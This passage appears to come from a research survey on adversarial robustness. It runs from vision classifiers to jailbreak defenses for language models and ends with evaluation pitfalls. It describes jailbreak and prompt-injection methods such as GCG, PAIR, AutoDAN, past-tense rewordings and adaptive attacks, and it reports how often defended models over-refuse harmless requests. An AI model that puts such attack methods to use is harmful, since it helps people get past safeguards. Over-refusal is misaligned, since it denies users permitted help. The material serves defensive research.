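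### Data on which no classifier resists both attacks

Their data has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example consists of one strong feature, $x_0$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1)$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is a random number whose average leans very slightly toward the label.

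Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta=0.02$. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 50.8% of the time. But for class $+1$, the sum of all the weak features has mean 200 and standard deviation 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with an $L_1$ budget of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1. The same budget spent on the weak features would move their sum, which has a mean of 200, by only 2. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200. The strong feature drops to 0.96 at worst and keeps its sign. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three classifiers under these two changes.

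| Classifier uses | No attack | Strong feature reversed | Weak features shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0 | 5.0 | 95.0 |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7 | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Best combination of the two | 99.2 | 90.2 | 9.8 |

The last two columns add up to 100 in every row, and the proof shows that they do so for any classifier. Reversing the strong feature of a $-1$ example produces an input whose strong feature points to $+1$ and whose weak features point to $-1$. Shifting the weak features of a $+1$ example produces exactly the same kind of input. The two need different labels, but no classifier can tell them apart. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ on these inputs, and $b$ the probability that it answers $+1$ on the opposite mixture. Its accuracies under the two attacks are then

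$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty=\tfrac12(1+a-b),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_1=\tfrac12(1+b-a)$$

and their sum is 1. An attacker who chooses the worst change within each budget can only lower them further. This is Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1: with an $L_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ and an $L_1$ budget of 2, no classifier has an average error below one half. They call such a pair mutually exclusive perturbations, because no classifier does better against the two on average than a constant guess.

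They proved nearly the same result for $L_\infty$ noise and small rotations or shifts of the picture. Here, the spatial attack hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore every position the strong feature might move to, but then it depends on the weak features, which noise can overwrite.

### What the theorem leaves open about photographs

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data is much simpler than real data, so the proof doesn't show the conflict is unavoidable in practice. The conflict also depends on the size of the budgets. If the $L_\infty$ budget in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the attack would lower the mean of the sum only from 200 to 100. A classifier using the sum would still be right about 84% of the time under that attack and nearly 98% of the time under the $L_1$ attack.

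The attacks in the theorem erase information, so a person would do no better than the classifier on the attacked examples. But people could still label most of the attacked photographs in Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues' test, so those images evidently contained enough information to identify the object. If a network can't resist all the attacks in that test at once, the features it learned are a more likely cause than a lack of usable features in the images.

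### Training on several attacks at once

One remedy is to train on more than one attack, which Tramèr and Boneh tried in two ways. The "max" scheme runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" scheme trains on all of the results. In both schemes, computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

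| Training | Unmodified images | $L_\infty$ noise | $L_1$ noise | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ noise | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| $L_1$ noise | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, "max" scheme | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The jointly trained network was 5.3 points less accurate against $L_\infty$ noise than the network that specialized in it, and 3.7 points less accurate against $L_1$ noise. Across the paper's experiments, joint training usually added 5 to 10 points of error. That loss is significant, but the two kinds of protection are far from mutually exclusive, since even the network trained only on $L_1$ noise kept 53.4% accuracy against $L_\infty$ noise.

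The accuracy loss was larger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Separate networks reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ noise, while a "max" network trained on all three reached 71.7%, 62.6% and 56.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of this loss to the search for attacks during training. The network had learned filters that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and $L_\infty$ noise is too small to lift those pixels past the threshold. $L_1$ and $L_2$ noise can, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so a gradient-based search can't identify which pixels to change. The network therefore looked robust to $L_1$ and $L_2$ noise during training but was later broken by attacks that don't use gradients, which suggests that some of the apparent conflict between attacks is a failure to find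 them in training.

Union accuracy can also overstate protection, because an attacker may combine types of change. When Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between $L_\infty$ noise and a small rotation and shift, the accuracy of their jointly trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Training jointly against several attacks has done little to improve robustness to attacks outside the training set. In ImageNet-UA, adding $L_\infty$ noise to $L_2$ training raised the best mean Unforeseen Attack Robustness (mUAR) by only 0.2 points.

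Laidlaw and colleagues ran the most demanding version, training CIFAR-10 classifiers on all four attacks in their test. Of the multi-attack schemes, "max" had the highest union accuracy, at 21.4%, compared with 14.7% for "avg" and 0.7% for picking one attack at random at each training step. The "max" network had 25.7% accuracy against $L_\infty$ noise and 30.5% against $L_2$ noise, compared with 49.0% and 47.8% for networks trained only on the attack in question. These losses of 23.3 and 17.3 points are much larger than 5 to 10 points.

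However, a conflict between the attacks can't fully explain those losses, because another single network was more accurate than the jointly trained "max" network against all four. That network, self-bounded PAT, trained on none of the four attacks and took a quarter of the time to train. It was only 1.6 points less accurate on unmodified images.

PAT reduced accuracy on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier labeled 94.8% of them correctly, compared with 82.4% for self-bounded PAT and 71.6% for AlexNet-bounded PAT, which had the best union accuracy. Training on $L_\infty$ noise alone reduced accuracy less, to 86.8%. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 72.6% with self-bounded PAT and to 75.7% with AlexNet-bounded PAT.

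### Looking for the same conflict in language models

In Hu and colleagues' comparison of DAT with earlier defenses, no defense raised any attack's success rate above the undefended model's, on either Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison therefore gives no sign that protecting a language model against one jailbreak makes it more vulnerable to another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scrambled requests and diffusion prompts worked on the undefended models at least 98% of the time, so a defense could hardly have made them more successful.

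In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) ran a wider range of attacks and found an exception. They trained Qwen2.5-32B only on persuasive rephrasings of harmful requests, written using 40 persuasion strategies. The table gives attack success rates in percent, each measured on 40 requests. The last row counts a request as broken if at least one attack in the full test succeeded on it.

| Attack | No defense | Rephrasings only | MixAT |
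|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 60.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 92.5 | 2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 17.5 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 70.0 | 80.0 | 7.5 |
| At least one attack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 |

On one of the four models in the main comparison, training on rephrasings made AutoDAN about three times as successful, an increase of 15 requests out of 40. Plain requests and GCG also succeeded more often, but only by three and four requests, which could be chance. On the other three models, the training made AutoDAN less successful, so the effect isn't general.

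A defense that adds a fixed piece of optimized text to every prompt had a similar problem on Llama-3-8B. It cut PAIR's success rate from 67.5% to 35.0%, but the success rate of human-written jailbreaks rose from 82.5% to 100%, and GCG's rose from 47.5% to 60.0%.

MixAT avoided the problem by perturbing the embeddings of the rephrasings. If $R(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of a request $x$, the allowed inputs are

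$$\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

where $x'+\delta$ stands for the perturbed embeddings of $x'$. By default, about half the training batches use these inputs and the rest use perturbed versions of the plain requests. On Qwen2.5-32B, every attack became less successful than it was on the undefended model. Whatever made AutoDAN more effective after training on rephrasings, it wasn't an unavoidable conflict between the two attacks.

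Dékány and colleagues also tested a variant that trains on rephrasings and on embedding perturbations but never combines them in one input. They compared it with MixAT on Zephyr-7B at nine proportions of rephrasings, and MixAT had the lower overall attack success rate at eight of them. In vision, too, attacks were more effective when they combined a rotation with noise, so training on the combination is a sensible precaution.

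### How refusal could move the cost

The conflict may be so uncommon in language models because refusal is the right answer to every harmful request. This is an inference that none of these papers tests.

Tramèr and Boneh's data can illustrate what changes when attackers alter only harmful requests. Let $+1$ mean a harmful request and $-1$ a harmless one, and suppose the model refuses whenever either the strong feature or the sum of the weak features indicates harm. If an attacker reverses the strong feature, the sum still catches about 97.7% of harmful requests, and if an attacker shifts the weak features, the strong feature still catches 95%. The theorem still holds because it also counts attacks on harmless requests, and this model would be easy to trick into refusing those.

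The model answers a harmless request only if both signals are right, so it refuses honest users more often. It refuses about 7% of unaltered harmless requests, compared with 2.3% if it used the sum alone. An attacker who makes both changes at once still nearly always gets an answer.

### Harmless requests that defended models refuse

If this explanation is right, defended models should refuse more harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful requests, without losing much knowledge. XSTest measures this over-refusal with 250 harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Hu and colleagues report the share of these requests that Llama-3-8B answered and its score on the MMLU knowledge test, both given here as percentages. Their version of MixAT also included GCG suffixes in training.

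| Defense | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CAT | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| MixAT with GCG | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 67.2 | 63.6 |

The first four defenses cut compliance by about 20 points, while MMLU barely changed. Circuit breakers appear to cause no loss, but Hu and colleagues note that the training data for circuit breakers included the XSTest dataset. The 67.2% therefore measures how well the model handles requests it saw in training, and is weak evidence of how often it would refuse new ones.

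These losses are hard to compare with PAT's because the CIFAR-10 figures come from ordinary test photographs, whereas XSTest consists entirely of borderline cases. A 20-point loss on XSTest could mean a much smaller loss in everyday use if people rarely ask such questions.

The *MixAT* results show a larger drop, from 98.0% to 40.0% for Llama-3-8B. The two papers' scores for the same undefended model differ by 32 points, so they must have run or scored the test differently, and comparisons between them are not very informative. As the refusal explanation predicts, MixAT protected Qwen2.5-32B well but lowered compliance to 47.2%, while training on rephrasings alone left compliance at 92.0% but gave poor protection.

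Other results show that the tradeoff between robustness and compliance isn't fixed. When all of MixAT's training batches used perturbed rephrasings, Zephyr-7B answered 93.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, and at least one attack worked on 12.5% of harmful requests, compared with 98.8% and 100% for the undefended model. Chance could account for some of this result. When Dékány and colleagues ran the default MixAT training three times with different random seeds, compliance was 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%, while the overall attack success rate was 12.5% each time. Models with the same measured robustness can therefore differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless requests.

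Training without plain harmful requests may have helped. Zephyr-7B also kept 94.0% compliance after training on rephrasings without perturbations, compared with 45.6% after a short run of CAT on plain requests. A short harmful request resembles an XSTest question much more than a long persuasive one does, so training on short requests may teach the model to refuse harmless questions that look similar. This is only a guess, and compliance varied too erratically at the intermediate proportions to confirm it.

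Besides increasing refusals, adversarial training can lower the quality of a model's answers. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades open-ended answers, MixAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 73.3% to 55.6%. Training on rephrasings alone lowered it to 58.6%, although that model still answered 84.4% of the XSTest requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it would not show a decline in the quality of written answers.

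A developer can adjust the balance after training. Dékány and colleagues had trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, and they multiplied its effect by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

Here $W_0$ is an original weight matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are the trained additions. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 led to much more over-refusal. Hu and colleagues varied DAT's training settings. DAT withstood diffusion prompts about as well as earlier methods did, with compliance close to the original model's, while the earlier methods had much lower compliance.

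### Text classifiers that cannot refuse

Spam filters and similar classifiers provide a partial check on the refusal explanation, because they have to label every message correctly. For *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers. They trained these classifiers against GCG, an attack that added ten optimized tokens to the end of each text.

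This training also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. When GCG instead inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning, although that test used only one random seed. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved during training.

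These classifiers gained protection against related attacks without refusing anything, and without the loss of ordinary accuracy common in vision. The type of attack may explain this. Adding tokens leaves the original message intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore the additions without giving up useful evidence. In Tramèr and Boneh's data, by contrast, the attacks overwrite the evidence. An attack that rewrites the whole message would be a harder test, but Howe and colleagues didn't include one.

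Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. At every size tested, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation favored the attacker, especially when the attack was unfamiliar to the defender. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

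### Ignoring changes that matter

Vision researchers have studied an error that resembles over-refusal. They call it excessive invariance, and it occurs when a model keeps its answer even though the right answer has changed.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could alter the content that determines the class of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing an ordinary network's hidden activations. This is a problem for defenses that measure distance inside a network. If two pictures of different things produce the same activations, the distance between them is zero, and the defense treats them as the same picture however small its bound is.

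Adversarial training can make a classifier more likely to miss changes that alter an image's correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded noise were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier trained to ignore changes of that size still labels the image a 3.

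Researchers tested an MNIST classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, it provably kept the original, correct label under any change that moved each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then looked for changes within this limit that would make people see a different digit. Their automated method found the most similar training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original toward it. They also made some examples by hand. The classifier agreed with human labelers on 60% of the automated examples and on 12% of the handmade ones, where random guessing would score about 10%. The guarantee was correct, but it also applied to altered images for which the original label was no longer right.

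A smaller bound would fix those errors, but it would no longer cover harmless changes such as a slight shift, which can be larger than some changes that turn one digit into another. Only a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid both problems. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying images perfectly, because anyone who had one could label a new image by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

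Over-refusal fits the same description. Changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and a model that refuses both has ignored a change that matters. The *MixAT* results support the comparison. Dékány and colleagues tested models on XSTest and on 40 simple harmless questions phrased like the harmful ones in their test. After MixAT training, Llama-3-8B answered 85.0% of the simple questions but only 40.0% of the XSTest requests, so its refusals were concentrated where harmless and harmful requests are hardest to tell apart. R2D2, the older defense trained on GCG suffixes, answered 30.0% of the simple questions and 33.6% of the XSTest requests, which looks more like a general tendency to refuse.

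The comparison has limits. The MNIST classifier's bound contained images of other digits, so its guarantee required it to misclassify them. In language models, swapping one token usually moves the embedding farther than CAT's usual bound allows. Most harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones therefore probably lie outside the region CAT trains on, and the model refuses them even though no training objective requires it to.

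If so, over-refusal should be easier to correct than excessive invariance, because developers can add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data without contradicting the rest of the objective. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for images, which is to train the classifier on more varied examples so that it learns which changes matter. The XSTest score of circuit breakers is consistent with this idea, but confirming it would require testing the model on harmless lookalikes it hasn't trained on.

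## What a test on held-out attacks can show

Supporters of all three views rely on held-out tests, in which researchers attack a model with methods they left out of its training. One working jailbreak proves that a defense can be broken, but an apparent failure may only mean that the attack was weak or that the judge missed its success. Vision researchers learned this when many published defenses failed under better tests, and most of their lessons have a counterpart in language models.

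### The choice of attacks decides the ranking

On the five attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues chose for ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT averaged 46.4% accuracy, about seven points above the 39.5% of $L_2$ training. On the eight attacks that Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues chose, PAT led by about one point. Someone could therefore make PAT look better or worse just by choosing the attacks.

Hu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B show the same effect. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) in percent, first over four attacks (GCG, PAIR, scrambled requests and repeated plain requests) and then over five, with the diffusion model's prompts added. The last column gives the share of the 100 harmful behaviors on which at least one of the five attacks worked.

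| Defense | Mean of four attacks | Mean of five attacks | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 59.8 | 100 |
| CAT | 4.3 | 21.0 | 88 |
| LAT | 6.3 | 23.8 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 20.3 | 34.6 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 17.4 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 31.3 | 29.6 | 88 |
| DAT | 4.5 | 10.0 | 36 |

A tester with only the first four attacks would rank MixAT first and find almost no difference between CAT and DAT, which failed 17 and 18 times in 400 tests. Adding the fifth attack puts DAT first and makes CAT's mean five times as high. Circuit breakers and training on generated prompts alone also swap places in the ranking.

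A mean gives every attack the same weight, as if the attacker picked one at random. Adding five attacks that never work would halve CAT's mean to 10.5% without making the model safer. Adding an attack can't lower the any-attack score, because the new attack either breaks more behaviors or leaves the score unchanged.

But the any-attack score also depends on which attacks the tester includes. For CAT, LAT and MixAT, it equals the success rate of the diffusion prompts alone, so the other four attacks succeeded only where those prompts also did. Without the diffusion prompts, CAT's score would be between 13% and 17%, depending on how much the successes of GCG and PAIR overlap, and DAT's would be between 8% and 18%, so we can't tell from these ranges which of the two is better.

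For images, Tramèr and Boneh likewise consider the worst case over all attacks the more natural measure for security, and Croce and Hein score classifiers the same way with AutoAttack.

Keeping test attacks secret is one way to stop developers from tuning a defense to them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) do this for single-prompt jailbreaks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both plainly and as jailbreaks, and report results for eleven attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with jailbreaks. The attacks were not strictly unforeseen, because they came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and developers may well have trained on similar ones.

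Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A model that reacts to the look of a prompt could do very well on familiar jailbreaks but fail on one that looks different. A tester could check for this by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak formats and seeing whether the model refuses those too.

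### A scale for the strength of an attack

A held-out test can also mislead if it uses only one strength of attack. Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on $L_2$ noise and attacked it with warping. The network seemed to resist weak warping well, but the protection disappeared when the warping was strong. A tester who tried only one weak setting would have concluded that robustness transfers from noise to warping.

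ImageNet-UA scores each attack at six sizes. The researchers tried to choose sizes that made the attacks about equally hard. For Gabor noise, they considered ten sizes from 6.25 to 3,200, each double the last, and measured the best accuracy that adversarial training could reach at each. They kept the six sizes whose accuracies came closest to those for $L_\infty$ noise.

Text has no obvious size, but a tester can vary how much the attacker spends. The simplest measure is the number of attempts. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

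$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a $p=1\%$ chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63.4% for a hundred, so the same defense can look excellent or poor depending on how many attempts the tester makes.

Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so testers have to measure how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, a single past-tense rewording worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. If attempts were independent, at least one in twenty would almost always succeed at that rate, but trying twenty rewordings succeeded on only 88% of requests. Some requests must have been much harder to get answered than others.

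Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, criticize papers for comparing attacks that try many prompts with attacks that prepare one prompt and test it once. They also object that testers usually record only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token. Deployed chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work if sent again.

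Compute is a second possible scale. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request for GCG with its default settings, and about 60,000 forward passes for PAIR. Most papers report one setting per attack, usually the one with the highest success rate. Reporting only that setting makes GCG look less efficient than it is, since it often succeeds with far fewer steps. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same amount of compute or at the same success rate.

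A third scale measures how unnatural the prompt is. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in about a trillion tokens of text. For eight consecutive tokens $w_1,\dots,w_8$, they compute the perplexity

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{C(w_{n-1})}{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}\right)^{1/7}$$

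where $C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs. They add 1 to each pair's count so that a pair missing from the text doesn't make the perplexity infinite. A prompt is allowed only if its perplexity stays below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of natural text meets.

Suppose that, in ordinary text, each token follows the one before it one time in 100, which gives a perplexity of 100. If one of the seven pairs is so odd that its second token follows the first only once in 100 million times, the perplexity rises to about 720, which the filter still allows. If four pairs are that odd, the perplexity is about 270,000, and the filter blocks the prompt.

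The filter blocked nearly all the prompts that GCG normally produces. It also blocked those of PRS, an attack that puts the request into a written template and improves a suffix by random search. Boreiko and colleagues then changed both attacks to search only among prompts the filter allowed. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate fell from 28% without the filter to 24% with it, and PRS's fell from 89% to 82%. A tester who had only replayed the old prompts would have thought the filter stopped both attacks.

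Lowering the perplexity limit leaves the attacker fewer prompts to choose from, as lowering $\varepsilon$ leaves fewer images. But perplexity measures only how ordinary the text looks, so a harmful request reworded as a question about the past should pass any limit that lets normal users' prompts through. The perplexity limit is therefore useful for comparing suffix attacks, while attempts and compute can be counted for any jailbreak.

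Testers of language models also rarely know how low an attack's success rate could go. In ImageNet-UA, this reference point comes from training a network on each test attack. For past-tense questions, it can come from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which learned to resist the attack completely but also refused some harmless requests. Compared with that model, a defense that still answers 10% of harmful past-tense requests is doing badly.

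### Weak searches that look like strong defenses

Even at full strength, an attack can fail because it searches poorly for damaging changes to the image. The best-known cause in vision is gradient masking, in which such changes exist but the network's gradients don't lead the attack to them.

The threshold filters in Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks left PGD with no gradient to follow on black pixels. Attacks that use only a network's decisions don't need the gradient, and they cut the jointly trained network's accuracy to 52%.

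The results for the network trained on $L_\infty$ noise alone were even more misleading. Its loss under gradient-based $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks was lower than that of networks trained on those attacks. But its true accuracy against $L_2$ changes was at most 11.3%, compared with 71.8% for the network trained on them. In a held-out test with PGD, it would have appeared to transfer extremely well to unseen attacks.

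Gradient-based searches can also mislead when the defense works with a network's features, as PAT and LAT do. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, changed a batch of training images within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 so as to move their features as far as possible from those of the original batch. They measured the distance between the two batches as

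$$D=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\left(1-\cos(f_i,f'_j)\right)$$

Here $f_i$ are the features of the original images, $f'_j$ are those of the altered ones, and $T$ is the matching between the two batches with the smallest total distance. Suppose two images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack swaps them. Both images' features have moved a long way, but $D$ is zero because each altered image matches the other original. To increase $D$, the attack has to move features away from the whole original batch. The attack doesn't use the labels. Zhang and Wang hoped this would produce more varied training images than pushing each image toward a wrong class.

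On CIFAR-10, the network appeared much more robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. It kept 70.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 44.9% for ordinary adversarial training. Under a stronger version of the attack, with a different loss and 100 steps, the figures were 60.6% and 45.4%.

Croce and Hein then tested both kinds of network with AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy in percent against AutoAttack's four attacks and against one variant it doesn't include, the untargeted margin attack.

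| Attack | Feature scattering | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Improved PGD, usual loss | 64.4 | 44.8 |
| Improved PGD, margin loss, untargeted | 49.0 | 46.0 |
| Improved PGD, margin loss, targeted | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Smallest successful change, targeted | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| Random search without gradients | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| AutoAttack (worst of its four parts) | 36.6 | 44.0 |

The ranking reversed. Feature scattering had been 15 points ahead in Zhang and Wang's harder test and was now more than seven points behind.

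Most of the difference came from the loss that the attack maximized. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks toward zero when a network is very confident, and a network can raise its confidence without changing any decision by multiplying all its logits by a constant. The margin loss divides one difference between logits by another, so the constant cancels. The targeted version also searches separately for a change to the input that produces each of the nine wrong classes. Ordinary adversarial training lost less than two points when the attack changed, while feature scattering lost 27.

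The table also shows a warning sign that could be found without a new loss. Against feature scattering, random search did better than PGD with the usual loss. Random search uses less information about the network than PGD and normally does worse, as it did against ordinary adversarial training, so PGD must have been missing changes that would have worked. Zhang and Wang had tested their classifier on altered images made for other networks, and it kept at least 79.8% accuracy, but this was little evidence of robustness because such images are a weak attack.

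Adversarial Feature Desensitization also lost nearly all its lead under AutoAttack. But PAT's results against ordinary noise held up when Liang and colleagues used stronger attacks, so training on features doesn't always produce false robustness. Because it sometimes does, LAT and CAT need to be tested against more than a few standard attacks before anyone can trust a low attack success rate.

In language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that published defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of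 the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defenses that did best against fixed attacks, so the fixed tests were a poor guide for choosing among defenses.

Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect as a masked gradient. Llama-2-7B begins every answer with an invisible space token. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with and without accounting for this token, and after 250 steps the attack had succeeded on 91% of requests with the token accounted for and 63% without. Someone who made this mistake while testing a defense could easily credit the defense with the 28-point drop. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable choices about formatting, numerical precision and permitted tokens.

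### Faults that language adds

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, but jailbreak tests usually have a few hundred requests at most, so chance can produce large differences. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Several results for CAT and MixAT come from only 40 requests. By the same method, an attack that fails on all 40 could still have a true success rate of up to 8.8%. In Hu and colleagues' test, PAIR succeeded 13 times in 100 against CAT and 8 times against DAT, and the intervals (7.1% to 21.2% and 3.5% to 15.2%) overlap heavily. Small tests take little compute and can still detect large effects, such as the fall from 88% to 36% in the any-attack score.

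These intervals are valid only if the judge is right. Beyer and his co-authors ran two widely used judges on about 5.3 million answers and found that success rates differed between the judges by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models. They also reexamined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts, reading the numbers off a published chart. According to the automated judge, o1 handled 274 prompts safely and Claude handled 247, a gap that chance would rarely produce ($p\approx0.004$). Human judges rated 92% of o1's answers and 90% of Claude's as safe, which is no clear difference ($p\approx0.38$). Larger internal tests still supported OpenAI's conclusion.

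*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from attacked models. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The result sounds worse than it is, because people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. But those flagged answers are the ones that papers count as successful attacks, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. (The paper gives this group as 78% of the total, but the counts make it 22%.)

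False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that gets 1,000 refusals has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. False alarms may have affected the comparison of defenses on Llama-3-8B, where scrambled requests succeeded 56% of the time against circuit breakers. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that models with circuit breakers cause more false alarms than others. Scrambled requests never succeeded against CAT, so the judge evidently classified CAT's refusals correctly, and false alarms are a less likely explanation for the 88% success rate of diffusion prompts against CAT.

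*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. With a precision of 50%, a measured ASR of 40% becomes 20%. The precision has to be measured on the same attack and model, because judges make different mistakes on different kinds of answer. Maple and colleagues had to leave a twelfth attack out of their results because their judges couldn't assess it properly.

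Parts of the test can also leak into training, which undermines the claim that an attack was held out. For this reason, Kang and colleagues advise developers not to train on ImageNet-UA's six attacks. In language models the overlap can be harder to see. GCG, AutoDAN and several other attacks all search for prompts that make the model begin with a set phrase, usually "Sure, here". A defense trained against this phrase can stop unseen attacks just because they target the same words. R2D2, trained on GCG suffixes, resisted AutoDAN fairly well but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on the phrase.

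Beyer and colleagues tested whether models avoid a particular opening phrase by asking 25 of them for a harmless blog post about a programming library and measuring the probability each assigned to an answer beginning with "Sure, here's a blog post". Many of the models trained for safety, including versions with CAT, LAT and circuit breakers, gave it an extremely low probability. Undefended Llama-3-8B also gave it one of the lowest probabilities, so the defenses can't be the only cause. Still, GCG and AutoDAN may have low success rates partly because a model avoids one opening phrase, and an attack that aims for a different one could do better.

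### What a claim of unforeseen robustness should report

- Every attack, prompt collection and target phrase that the developers used in training or tuning, so that readers can judge which test attacks were really new.
- The success rate of each attack separately, and the share of requests on which at least one attack worked.
- How success grows with the number of attempts or the amount of compute.
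- The results of attacks adapted to the finished defense, and evidence that the same attacks work on an undefended model.
- The number of requests, confidence intervals, and the judge's error rate on a sample of answers that people have checked for that attack and that defense.
- How often the model refuses harmless requests, including harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.
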